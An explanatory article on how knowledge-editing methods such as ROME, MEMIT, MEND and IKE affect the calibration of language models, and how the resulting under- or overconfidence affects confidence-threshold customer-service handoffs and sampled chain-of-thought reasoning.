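# Reliability of edited language models: the gap between confidence and accuracy after knowledge editing

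## What knowledge editing is, and two meanings of "reliability"

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing a trained language model's answer about one chosen fact without retraining it. A developer might use it to update the name of a prime minister after the previous one leaves office. Researchers use the word "reliability" for two things that anyone relying on the edited model needs to know: whether it gives the new answer, and whether the probability it attaches to its answers is a fair guide to how often they are right.

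### Token probabilities and the case for editing

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software then picks the next token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If "United States of America" is four tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

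*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an edit with the prompt "The name of the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is". Before the edit, the model continues with "United States of America". After the edit, it continues with "Syria". The new answer that an edit should produce, here "Syria", is called the edit target.

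The claim that DiCaprio is Syrian is deliberately false. If researchers tested an editing method only on true facts, they could not easily tell whether the model gave the right answer because of the edit or would have given it anyway. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that before any editing, GPT-2 XL already gave the "new" answer 22% of the time on zsRE, a standard set of factual questions. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that models initially treat as unlikely.

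In practice, people mostly want edits that insert true facts. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, describe a model trained in 2019 that still rates Theresa May as more likely than Boris Johnson to be the British prime minister. Retraining a large model to fix one name is too expensive. The obvious shortcut is fine-tuning, which means running a little more ordinary training on the corrected sentence alone, but this tends to change other facts too. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the model GPT-J on single false facts, it gave the new answer every time, but it also got nearly 90% of the questions about neighbouring subjects wrong. In the DiCaprio example, that would be like the model also calling most other American actors Syrian.

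### Three families of method

Some methods first locate the weights that matter for a fact and then change those. Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name inside the model, then restored one internal state at a time to see which restorations recovered the right answer. This pointed them to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table from keys (the subject) to values (what the layer returns about it). It computes a key $k_*$ for "Leonardo DiCaprio", searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Syria" probable, and adds a small correction to $W$ so that the key retrieves the new value. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the correction over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.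 *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the correction to directions that leave a large sample of other stored facts untouched. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit passed CounterFact's success test on 98.9% of the edited prompts, against 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME.

MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks to edit a model. These networks take the gradient, the weight change that fine-tuning on "Syria" would call for, and transform it into a more targeted change. Doing this for a full weight matrix with $d^2$ entries would take far too much computation, but the gradient for a single token is the product of two vectors of length $d$, so the networks only need to process those vectors. Their training rewards the new answer on related questions and penalises any change in the model's output on unrelated ones. *PropMEND*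 (2025) keeps the gradient-transforming step but changes what the auxiliary networks train on.

The third approach leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called IKE. The prompt starts with worked examples (32 in the main experiments), chosen for their similarity to the new fact. Some repeat a new fact word for word, some apply it to a rephrased question, and some show an unrelated fact staying the same. Then comes a line beginning "New Fact:" that gives DiCaprio's citizenship as Syrian, followed by the question. The "edited model" is therefore the old model plus a longer prompt, and without the added text it answers that DiCaprio is American again. Because IKE doesn't require computing gradients, Zheng and colleagues could apply it to OPT-175B, a model with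 175 billion parameters.

### The usual scores, and the first meaning

Three scores recur across this literature. For example, an edit might change Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship to Syria. Edit success is the share of prompts, worded exactly as in the edit, on which the model gives the edit target, here "Syria". Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". Locality is the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay the same, so that Kate Winslet remains British. The names vary between papers, and the ROME and MEMIT papers use "efficacy" for edit success and "specificity" for locality.

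Most papers call the first of these scores "reliability". The usage goes back at least to Mitchell and colleagues, who call an editor reliable if the edited model predicts the new answer on the edited input. Confusingly, they reserve "edit success" for an average over the edited input and its rephrasings. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) define reliability the same way in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, list "reliability, generalization, and locality" as the established dimensions. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends IKE, uses edit success as its reliability metric. In an editing paper, "99% reliability" nearly always means that 99% of the edits worked.

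Edit success measures which answer wins, but not by how much. CounterFact's test is looser still, since it counts an edit as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. Meng and colleagues also reported the average margin between the two probabilities. With MEND on GPT-2 XL, the new answer beat the old one on 99.1% of edited prompts, and the average margin was 71 percentage points. On rephrased prompts, the new answer still won 65.4% of the time, but the average margin was only 12 points.

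### The second meaning: confidence against accuracy

Hasegawa and colleagues define reliability as the difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which for an answer of several tokens is the product of the token probabilities. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the one counted as correct, which for an edited model is the edit target. Taken literally, this definition would give a model higher reliability for a larger difference, even though a large difference means a bad model. It makes more sense to call a model reliable when the difference is close to zero, so "reliability" has that sense from here on, and the older score is still called "edit success".

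A model that answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 points, and a user who trusts its probabilities will accept wrong answers. If it instead averaged 60% confidence and got 85 right, it would be underconfident by 25 points, and the user would reject correct answers.

A model can have perfect edit success and still be unreliable, in the sense that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Suppose someone makes 100 edits like the DiCaprio one, and after each of them the edit target has probability 0.40 while the old answer has 0.35. The target is the most probable answer every time, so edit success is 100%, but confidence is only 40%, which makes the model underconfident by 60 points. Conversely, if only half the edits work and the model puts about 50% on each of its answers, edit success is poor but confidence matches accuracy.

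Real models show a milder version. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a published "Reliability" score of 1.0000 for IKE on Llama 2 7B with zsRE questions. Hasegawa and colleagues ran the same combination with the same toolkit, EasyEdit, and also found 100% accuracy on the original prompts, with confidence less than half a point lower. On rephrased prompts, accuracy was 98.6% but average confidence was roughly 87%, a gap of 11.5 points. A gap can also appear on the original prompts. With IKE on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and a different set of facts, accuracy on those prompts was again 100%, but average confidence was only 93.5%.

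By this definition, 93.5% is a small fault even though every answer was right, and the usual aim of editing supports that reading. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, observe that existing editors assume a single correct answer for each edit. They treat ordinary editing as the special case in which that answer should have probability one. They focus instead on questions with several defensible answers, such as a diagnosis on which doctors disagree, where pushing one answer towards certainty would be a mistake.

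Other researchers have started to track the same quantity, though not always under the same name. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), which cites Hasegawa and colleagues, reports a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy for 57 checkpoints of an edited Qwen model, along with scores for general ability.

### The paper behind the claim

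Hasegawa and colleagues cite *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) for the statement that reliability remains a challenge in knowledge editing. That paper, by computer scientists and a philosopher, critiques model editing as a whole. It starts from the premise that editing a model amounts to belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Because of this framing, all twelve open problems it lists loosely concern rational belief, but five directly concern probabilities or how a rational agent would update them.

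One is the problem of background beliefs. The conclusions an agent should draw from new evidence depend on its prior beliefs, so nobody can call an edited model's conclusions irrational without knowing those beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had checked them. Another is the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so it is unclear what probability the edited model should assign to "American". The DiCaprio edit has the same problem because it doesn't specify whether he was born in Syria or acquired citizenship later.

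A third problem is that test data is hard to label. If a model is edited to say that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the animal being venomous should change, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. The fourth is that models may have no learned mechanism for revising beliefs. Editing usually consists of a few steps of optimisation towards a new output, much like ordinary next-token training, and Hase and colleagues see little reason why that should amount to a rational update. They acknowledge some evidence for such a mechanism, since models in training sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

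The last of the five is the most closely related to confidence. It is not clear how to edit a credence, or degree of belief. A model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give the answer a probability of 0.8, or it can produce, with near certainty, a sentence containing the words "I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the token probability to 0.95 may leave the sentence unchanged, and an edit to the sentence may push the token probability to 1. Hase and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows which of the two ways a given model uses, particularly after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. This matters for every result measured from token probabilities, including those of Hasegawa and colleagues.

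The other seven problems have less to do with probability:

- how to test edits so drastic that nobody knows their consequences (the moon is made of cheese);
- edits that arrive without a source or a context;
- how much computation a model should spend on staying consistent;
- vague factual claims in test sets;
- tests that turn true answers false when the practical need is to correct errors;
- whether a model has beliefs of its own or simulates the various authors of its training text;
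- whether it is more like an agent or a database.

None of the twelve is the difference between confidence and accuracy, and Hase and colleagues do not define reliability that way. They come closest in their closing list of research directions, where they say tests should check whether edited beliefs are "appropriately confident". The citation therefore supports the broad point that probabilities after editing are an open problem, but support for the definition itself has to come from the work of Hasegawa and colleagues.

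Hase and colleagues did test edited probabilities, but against a different standard, the probabilities of an idealised Bayesian agent. They built an artificial world from 100,000 facts in the database Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects how likely they are to have a given occupation. They trained a small model of 83 million parameters from scratch on sentences about this world. The Bayesian agent calculated its probabilities by counting how often each statement occurred in the same sentences. To make an edit, they gave the agent extra observations of the new fact, either 1,000 or just enough to bring its probability to 0.95. For each of 5,000 test edits, they could then calculate exactly what probabilities the model should assign to the edited fact and its consequences.

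The most informative cases are those where the edit should also have changed the answer to a second question. In one example, changing where a woman was educated to a university in San Salvador should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. Across such cases, the edited model agreed with the Bayesian agent on the edited fact 100% of the time and on the consequence 1% of the time. Its probability for the edited fact was off by 0.04 on average, down from 0.20 before the edit. For the consequence, the average error rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The fall to 1% is unlikely to be noise, but this was one small model and one editing method (a light form of fine-tuning), and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better.

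A Bayesian standard is stricter than reliability. It specifies what each probability should be, given the evidence, whereas confidence and accuracy can only be compared over many answers. Suppose that after a round of edits, the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that each of half the people concerned is a politician, and 0.1 for each of the others. If a model assigns 0.5 to everyone, its confidence matches its accuracy because about half of them are politicians, but its probability for each person is off by 40 percentage points. A reliable edited model may therefore still assign probabilities that its edits don't support.

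Hasegawa and colleagues write that challenges remain in knowledge editing, "one of which is reliability", but they do not call it the central one.

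## Using confidence to decide which FAQ answers to send

A gap between confidence and accuracy does harm when someone acts on the confidence. In an appendix, Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a system in which a language model answers customers' frequently asked questions (FAQ). If an answer's probability is above a threshold, the software sends it straight to the customer. Otherwise a human operator handles the question.

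Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and edits its model to match. If the edited model is overconfident, some wrong answers pass the confidence threshold, and customers read that they can still return a coat after three weeks. If it is underconfident, it produces "14 days" but with too low a probability, so an operator has to type the same answer. Hasegawa and colleagues argue both points from the design of the system. They didn't build such a system or count how many answers an edited model would wrongly send or hold back.

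### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Say a handoff costs 4, mostly in staff time, and a wrong answer costs 40, in refunds and complaints. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, sending it costs $40(1-p)$ on average. Sending is therefore cheaper than a handoff when

$$40(1-p) < 4, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 1 - \frac{4}{40} = 0.9.$$

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general rule for language-model agents that can either act or ask a human. If the confidence scores are the true probabilities of being right, expected cost is lowest when the agent acts only on scores above 1 − (handoff cost / error cost).

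When confidence scores don't match accuracy, the same threshold wastes money. If a model is 95% accurate on 1,000 questions but scores every answer 0.80, all the answers fall below 0.9 and the questions go to staff, which costs 4,000. Sending the answers would have produced 50 errors and cost 2,000. If the model is 70% accurate but scores every answer 0.95, the software sends all 1,000 answers. The 300 wrong ones cost 12,000, while staff could have handled all the questions for 4,000.

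At these prices, overconfidence is more expensive than underconfidence. Handing off an answer that was certain to be right wastes 4, while sending one that was certain to be wrong wastes 36, the 40 for the mistake less the 4 saved on the handoff. Hasegawa and colleagues mostly found underconfidence after successful edits, so the typical edited model would make the less expensive error here. If a handoff cost 20, however, the threshold would drop to 0.5 and either error would waste 20.

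The calculation also assumes that staff are always right. If they get 5% of questions wrong, a handoff costs 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 6, and the threshold falls to 0.85. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper about training customer-support agents, instead treats operators' replies as references that may be wrong. The calculation further assumes that all wrong answers cost the same, that a handoff still costs 4 when the queue is long, that correct answers cost nothing, and that the shop knows all these figures. A wrong return period and a wrong allergy warning plainly don't cost the same, so a real system would probably need different thresholds for different topics even if its scores were perfect.

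### Moving the threshold

If all the scores are off by the same amount, the shop can correct for this by moving the threshold. In the underconfident example, every score was 0.15 too low, so lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 corrects the error exactly and reduces the cost from 4,000 to 2,000. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that adding a constant bias to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, so someone who knows the bias can cancel it.

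But an edited model also answers questions about many unedited facts, and the same confidence threshold applies to all its answers. Suppose 500 questions concern edited facts, on which the model is 95% accurate, and 500 concern unedited facts, on which it is 80% accurate. Suppose also that the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. That matches its accuracy on the unedited facts but is too low for the edited ones.

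| What the shop does | Cost, edited facts | Cost, unedited facts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold at 0.9, so staff handle everything | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Threshold at 0.75, so the software sends everything | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Send only the answers about edited facts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

No single threshold gives the total of 3,000, because the scores are identical. Lowering the threshold to suit the edited facts makes the overall result worse.

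The shop could keep two thresholds if it knew which questions depend on an edit. With IKE, the software could switch thresholds whenever it adds a new fact to the prompt. With ROME, the shop would have to compare each question with a list of its edits. The comparison is easy for "How long do I have to return a coat?" and harder for "I bought it on the 3rd, is it too late?"

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests show how much a single model's bias can vary, although none of their models was an edited one. They asked eight models to make predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences, and then to choose between acting on each prediction and passing it to a human. They used how often a model passed cases on to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%.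 But under individual conditions, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on some loan applications, to 27 points too high, on some comments. A correction based on the average would have left these errors almost unchanged. Because the estimates come from the models' choices rather than token probabilities, they support the general worry about varying bias more than the specific one about editing.

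*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in software that passes a task from a small model to a larger one when the small one is unsure. The usual chatbot threshold of 0.93 rejected many correct actions. For agents with a memory of earlier work, lowering it to 0.85 raised the share of actions that the small model kept from 14% to 100%. A low threshold also let through mistakes on hard actions, so the proposed system raises the threshold from about 0.84 to about 0.88 as the estimated difficulty increases.

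The shop can set the threshold more carefully by choosing it from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes a set of questions with known answers, estimates the error rate at each possible threshold, and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that sends the most answers while keeping this upper estimate below a target. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated. But the guarantee covers the average over all sent answers, so a low error rate on unedited facts can hide a high one on edited facts. The shop would also need to repeat the process after editing, since the labelled results come from the old model.

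### Ranking answers from most to least confident

The shop will do better at any threshold if right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Researchers use the term selective prediction, or selective answering, for answering only when confident, and they judge it with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, one ranks the answers by confidence and computes the error rate for the top answer, then the top two, and so on.

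Suppose three out of five answers are right. The table gives the error rate when those three have the highest confidence scores and when they have the lowest.

| Answers sent | Coverage | Error rate, right answers ranked first | Error rate, right answers ranked last |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
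| Average | | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The average in the last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Accuracy is 60% in both cases. When the right answers come first, the shop can automate three out of five questions without error. When they come last, the lowest error rate the shop can get if it sends any answers is 40%, and it has to send all of them to get it.

AURC depends only on the order of the scores, and Anand (2026) confirmed in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* that rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. For example, a score of 0.6 for all five answers would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to send. Anand also found that AURC rose after 1,000 edits, even on facts that nobody had edited.

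Underconfidence can still worsen a ranking if it affects only some of the answers. Suppose the three right answers concern edited facts and would have scored 0.95 without the underconfidence caused by editing, while the two wrong ones concern unedited facts and score 0.85. If editing lowers the right answers to 0.80, they rank below the wrong ones, and AURC rises from 0.13 to 0.71. The order within each group stays the same, so a test of only edited facts, or only unedited ones, would miss the problem.

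Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested how well ordinary token probabilities rank answers. They used a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which got 81% of 10,705 questions right. Nearly all the questions were about a passage supplied with the question. For each way of scoring answers, they looked for the threshold at which the sent answers would be 95% accurate. The system could send only 15.4% of answers using token probability (averaged over the answer's tokens on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62.1% using a simple classifier that they trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state.

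Token probability and the classifier both did worse on six datasets that the classifier had not seen, where the model's accuracy was 65%. Token probability could automate 0.3% of answers and the classifier 20.7%, even though Alves and Vermeersch chose new thresholds using those same datasets. Part of the drop comes from the questions being harder, but Alves and Vermeersch could not separate this from the effect of the shift in the scores.

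They also asked the model to state its own confidence. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the classifier, yet no threshold on the stated scores gave 95% accuracy. The model had used eight different values, mostly close to its overall accuracy. Rescaling the classifier's scores later reduced its gap to 0.006 without changing the ranking of its answers. If this holds for edited models, closing the gap between confidence and accuracy would make a threshold easier to choose but would not by itself let a shop automate many more answers. These results come from one small model, though, and a stronger one might rank its answers better.

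### Handoff systems in practice

At least one customer-service system that hands uncertain cases to people has results from live use. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learns from operators' past sessions and proposes the next step, such as clicking a button or writing to the customer. At first, operators accept or correct each important step. A second model, the critic, learns from those decisions to estimate whether a proposed step is right. The software then carries out the steps that the critic scores above a threshold and leaves the rest to an operator. Borovkov and colleagues set the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automated steps, such as 90%.

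A trial with about 15,000 customers per group compared this system with ordinary human service. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, and average operator time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Operators who rated the outcomes without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in correctness. So a threshold on a confidence score can save a good deal of work. But the score came from the critic, which had 3.84% higher precision than a baseline using the model's own confidence. The system also did more than answer FAQs. In the earlier stage, operators had accepted between 85% and 92% of the common button clicks and chat transfers but only 51% of the messages to customers, the category that includes FAQ answers.

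Operators sometimes reject steps for reasons that have little to do with correctness. Borovkov and colleagues attributed 37.2% of the 9,370 rejected steps they examined to operators' preferences or to optional steps. An operator's verdict is therefore a noisy label for setting a threshold. Borovkov and colleagues also train separate models for different groups of customer issues and switch automation off for a group when its results deteriorate. A shop could treat questions about recently edited facts as one such group.

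Other systems decide when to hand a customer over to a person without using answer probability. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system built around FAQ entries that applies fixed rules based on how often it has asked for clarification and whether the customer has requested a person. Miscalibrated token probabilities would not directly affect that decision. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that, for a language-model agent that sorts urgent cases, more than 90% of the handoffs it made were appropriate (precision), and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have made (recall).

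A model can also decide when to hand off a case, but the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in how readily they did so. GPT-5-mini acted on its own prediction more than half the time once its accuracy exceeded about 53%. The researchers extrapolated that Llama 3.3 70B would hand off most cases even at 100% accuracy. Instructions about costs helped only under some conditions. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake costs four times as much as a handoff and gave it an accuracy estimate for each case, it made the cost-optimal decision 63.9% of the time, against 62.0% without the cost information. The share rose to 78.8% when they also let it reason at length before deciding.

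None of these systems used an edited model. The harm that Hasegawa and colleagues predict is therefore still an inference from two separate findings, that confidence thresholds can control real work and that editing can distort confidence.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Once a wrong answer passes the threshold, only the customer can catch it, and the customer normally sees the answer without its score. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look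 elsewhere and more likely to agree with a wrong answer.

People don't necessarily become more careful with an assistant as they use it more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer in four consecutive conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In a fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of. Students who learned the correct answer after every conversation gave in 67% of the time if the assistant had previously argued for right answers and 21% of the time if it had argued for wrong ones. Among students who received no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

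These rates probably don't apply to an FAQ service, because Jones and colleagues told the assistant to be persuasive and allowed it to lie. When it displayed a one-line message stating its answer, students without feedback gave in only 16% to 19% of the time. But those students already had a firm opinion, and people usually consult an FAQ service because they don't know the answer. In another experiment, where the last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure about, the assistant persuaded students without feedback about 90% of the time, whatever its record.

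Operators are in a different position if the software shows them the model's answer and its confidence score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was always 70% accurate. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Overconfident scores raised acceptance of wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and underconfident scores raised rejection of correct advice from 73% to 83%. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated scores, compared with 7.2 points with overconfident scores and 6.5 with underconfident ones. Only 26% of people noticed the overconfidence, and only 29% noticed the underconfidence.

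In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not improve significantly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that the AI's confidence score did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, and that its influence depended on the quality of the AI's explanation.

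With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a biased confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a series of AI judgements with confidence scores, asked whether each judgement was correct, and revealed the answer every time. People who saw overconfident scores accepted 62% of the wrong judgements in the first ten of fifty trials and 19% in the last ten. In effect, they had learned to require a higher score before accepting a judgement. But each person saw only one kind of bias. An operator of an edited model might need one correction for edited facts and another for everything else, and would have to know which facts had been edited.

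## Letting an edited model reason step by step

The FAQ system uses confidence to decide what to do with a finished answer. But token probabilities also influence which answer a model reaches, particularly if it writes out its reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model with the DiCaprio edit for the capital of his country of citizenship. The model might write that DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, then that the capital of Syria is Damascus, and answer "Damascus".

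Some models reason step by step only when prompted. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025), for example, tests edited models by prompting them to break a question into simpler ones, answer each in turn and then give a final answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of steps by default.

### How underconfidence lets in wrong tokens

Hasegawa and colleagues argue that underconfidence can make these chains go wrong. Their argument concerns top-p sampling, which they describe as the most common way of choosing tokens. The software sorts the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a chosen value $P$, and discards the rest. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws a token at random. If $V_P$ is the set it keeps, a token $x$ in that set has the new probability

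$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in V_P} p(y)}$$

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed this method as a compromise between always choosing very probable tokens, which produced text with too little variety, and drawing from the whole vocabulary, which produced poor text.

Suppose $P$ is 0.9 and each country is a single token. If the model gives "Syria" a probability of 0.95, the software keeps only "Syria" and always picks it. If the model gives "Syria" 0.80, "America" 0.12 and "Canada" 0.08, the software keeps both "Syria" and "America", because "Syria" alone is below 0.9. It then picks "Syria" with probability 0.80/0.92, or 87%, and "America" otherwise. Both edits would pass a test of edit success, because "Syria" ranks first in each case. Over ten steps that each have this 87% chance, if the draws are independent, the chance of picking the right token every time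 is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%.

Hasegawa and colleagues didn't test this, and they list multi-step questions as future work, but their measurements suggest that edited models can fall below such a threshold. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, average confidence was about 94% on the original prompts but only 55% on rephrased ones, where accuracy was 69%. The 55% figure is probably the better guide, because a model writing its own steps will rarely reproduce the exact wording of the edit. It somewhat exaggerates the problem, though, because it includes wrong answers and because a long answer has lower confidence than any single token in it.

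### Which objections matter

The failure disappears if the software always takes the most probable token. *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (2024) tests models on questions that depend on edited facts. It sets the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) to zero in all its experiments, so the problem could not have appeared there. Setting the temperature to zero is a simple fix for someone who needs one factual answer, but it doesn't help systems that generate many chains and choose the most common answer, because all the chains would be identical.

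Low probability does damage whether or not the model is underconfident, but underconfidence makes the damage much larger. Suppose a calibrated model gives its three candidates probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 at every step, and each is right that often. Always taking the top token would get ten steps right 11% of the time, and sampling would cut this to 3%. If the model is underconfident, with the same probabilities but a top token that is always right, sampling cuts the figure from 100% to 25%.

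The figure of ten steps is harder to defend because few tokens in a chain are decisive. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) observes that many high-probability tokens are generic and that a model's uncertainty is concentrated in a small share of the remaining tokens. Only the tokens that state an edited fact are at risk from an edit. In the main dataset of MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts, 81% of the items involve one or two edits. At the probabilities above, a model has a 76% chance of getting two edits right.

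The draws aren't independent either. Once the model has written "Syria", it predicts the rest of the text partly from that word, so a second mention of DiCaprio's citizenship will probably agree with the first. If the first draw determined all the others, the model would get all ten steps right 87% of the time. The 25% figure is therefore probably too low, but the basic concern remains, because one draw of "America" can then lead the whole chain to Washington.

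Finally, a model may correct a mistake as it reasons. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that cut off correct chains of reasoning, inserted a false claim and let the model continue. In one example the model carried the claim through to its final answer, in another it dropped the claim after a few steps, and in a third it rejected the claim at once. Such self-correction is a safeguard against unlucky sampling in an ordinary model, but it is much less reassuring in an edited one. The edited model's other knowledge still supports the old answer, so the model may "correct" Syria back to the United States.

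So the argument holds wherever software samples tokens, but 25% is close to a worst case.

### Discarding chains with low confidence

A chain can also reach the right answer but be outvoted by other chains. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model answers each question many times and the final answer is chosen by a vote that gives more weight to more confident chains. The method can also drop the least confident chains.

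The confidence score here is not the probability of the chosen token. For each position $i$, Fu and colleagues take the $k$ most probable tokens and compute

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

The score is high when the model is confident, because the other candidate tokens then have very negative log probabilities. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give a score of 2.5, while 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 give 1.6. To score a whole chain, Fu and colleagues average these values over all or part of it. One version uses only the last 2,048 tokens. Another averages over a sliding window and takes the lowest value, so a single low-confidence stretch lowers the chain's score.

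The method often works well on unedited models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition with an equal vote among 512 chains per question. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings raised its accuracy to 99.9%. The same change raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 82.3% to 87.4%. The method can also stop a chain as soon as its confidence drops too low, which cut generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

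With an edited model, the vote could pick the wrong answer. Suppose six reasoning chains reach "Damascus" and four reach "Washington". An equal vote picks Damascus. But if each Damascus chain scores 1.6 and each Washington chain scores 2.5, the weighted vote picks Washington by 10.0 to 9.6.

That example requires the whole chain to be less confident, but one edited fact would hardly lower a chain's confidence. In a window of 2,048 tokens, lowering a single token's score from 2.5 to 1.6 changes the average by less than 0.001. Fu and colleagues also set the cut-off separately for each question, so if every chain's confidence fell equally, the filter would still keep the same chains. Filtering would remove correct answers only if the chains that use the new fact were less confident than the others over a long stretch.

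A score based only on the least probable tokens would be more sensitive. *Filtered Reasoning Score* averages the lowest 10% of token probabilities in each chain, or about 20 tokens in a 200-token chain. It uses this average to choose which chains to examine when judging a model's reasoning, so underconfidence about edited facts could exclude sound chains from the assessment.

### When the false step is the confident one

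Overconfidence causes the opposite problem. If a wrong token has probability 0.95 and $P$ is 0.9, the software excludes the right token before drawing. Every chain then contains the same mistake, so voting cannot correct it. If the wrong token is somewhat less probable, a few chains will avoid it, but a filter that favours confident chains may discard them.

Fu and colleagues found that filtering reduced accuracy in this way on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Keeping only the chains with the most confident endings lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, while keeping 90% of the chains left it unchanged. They attribute such losses to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong, which they call a key limitation.

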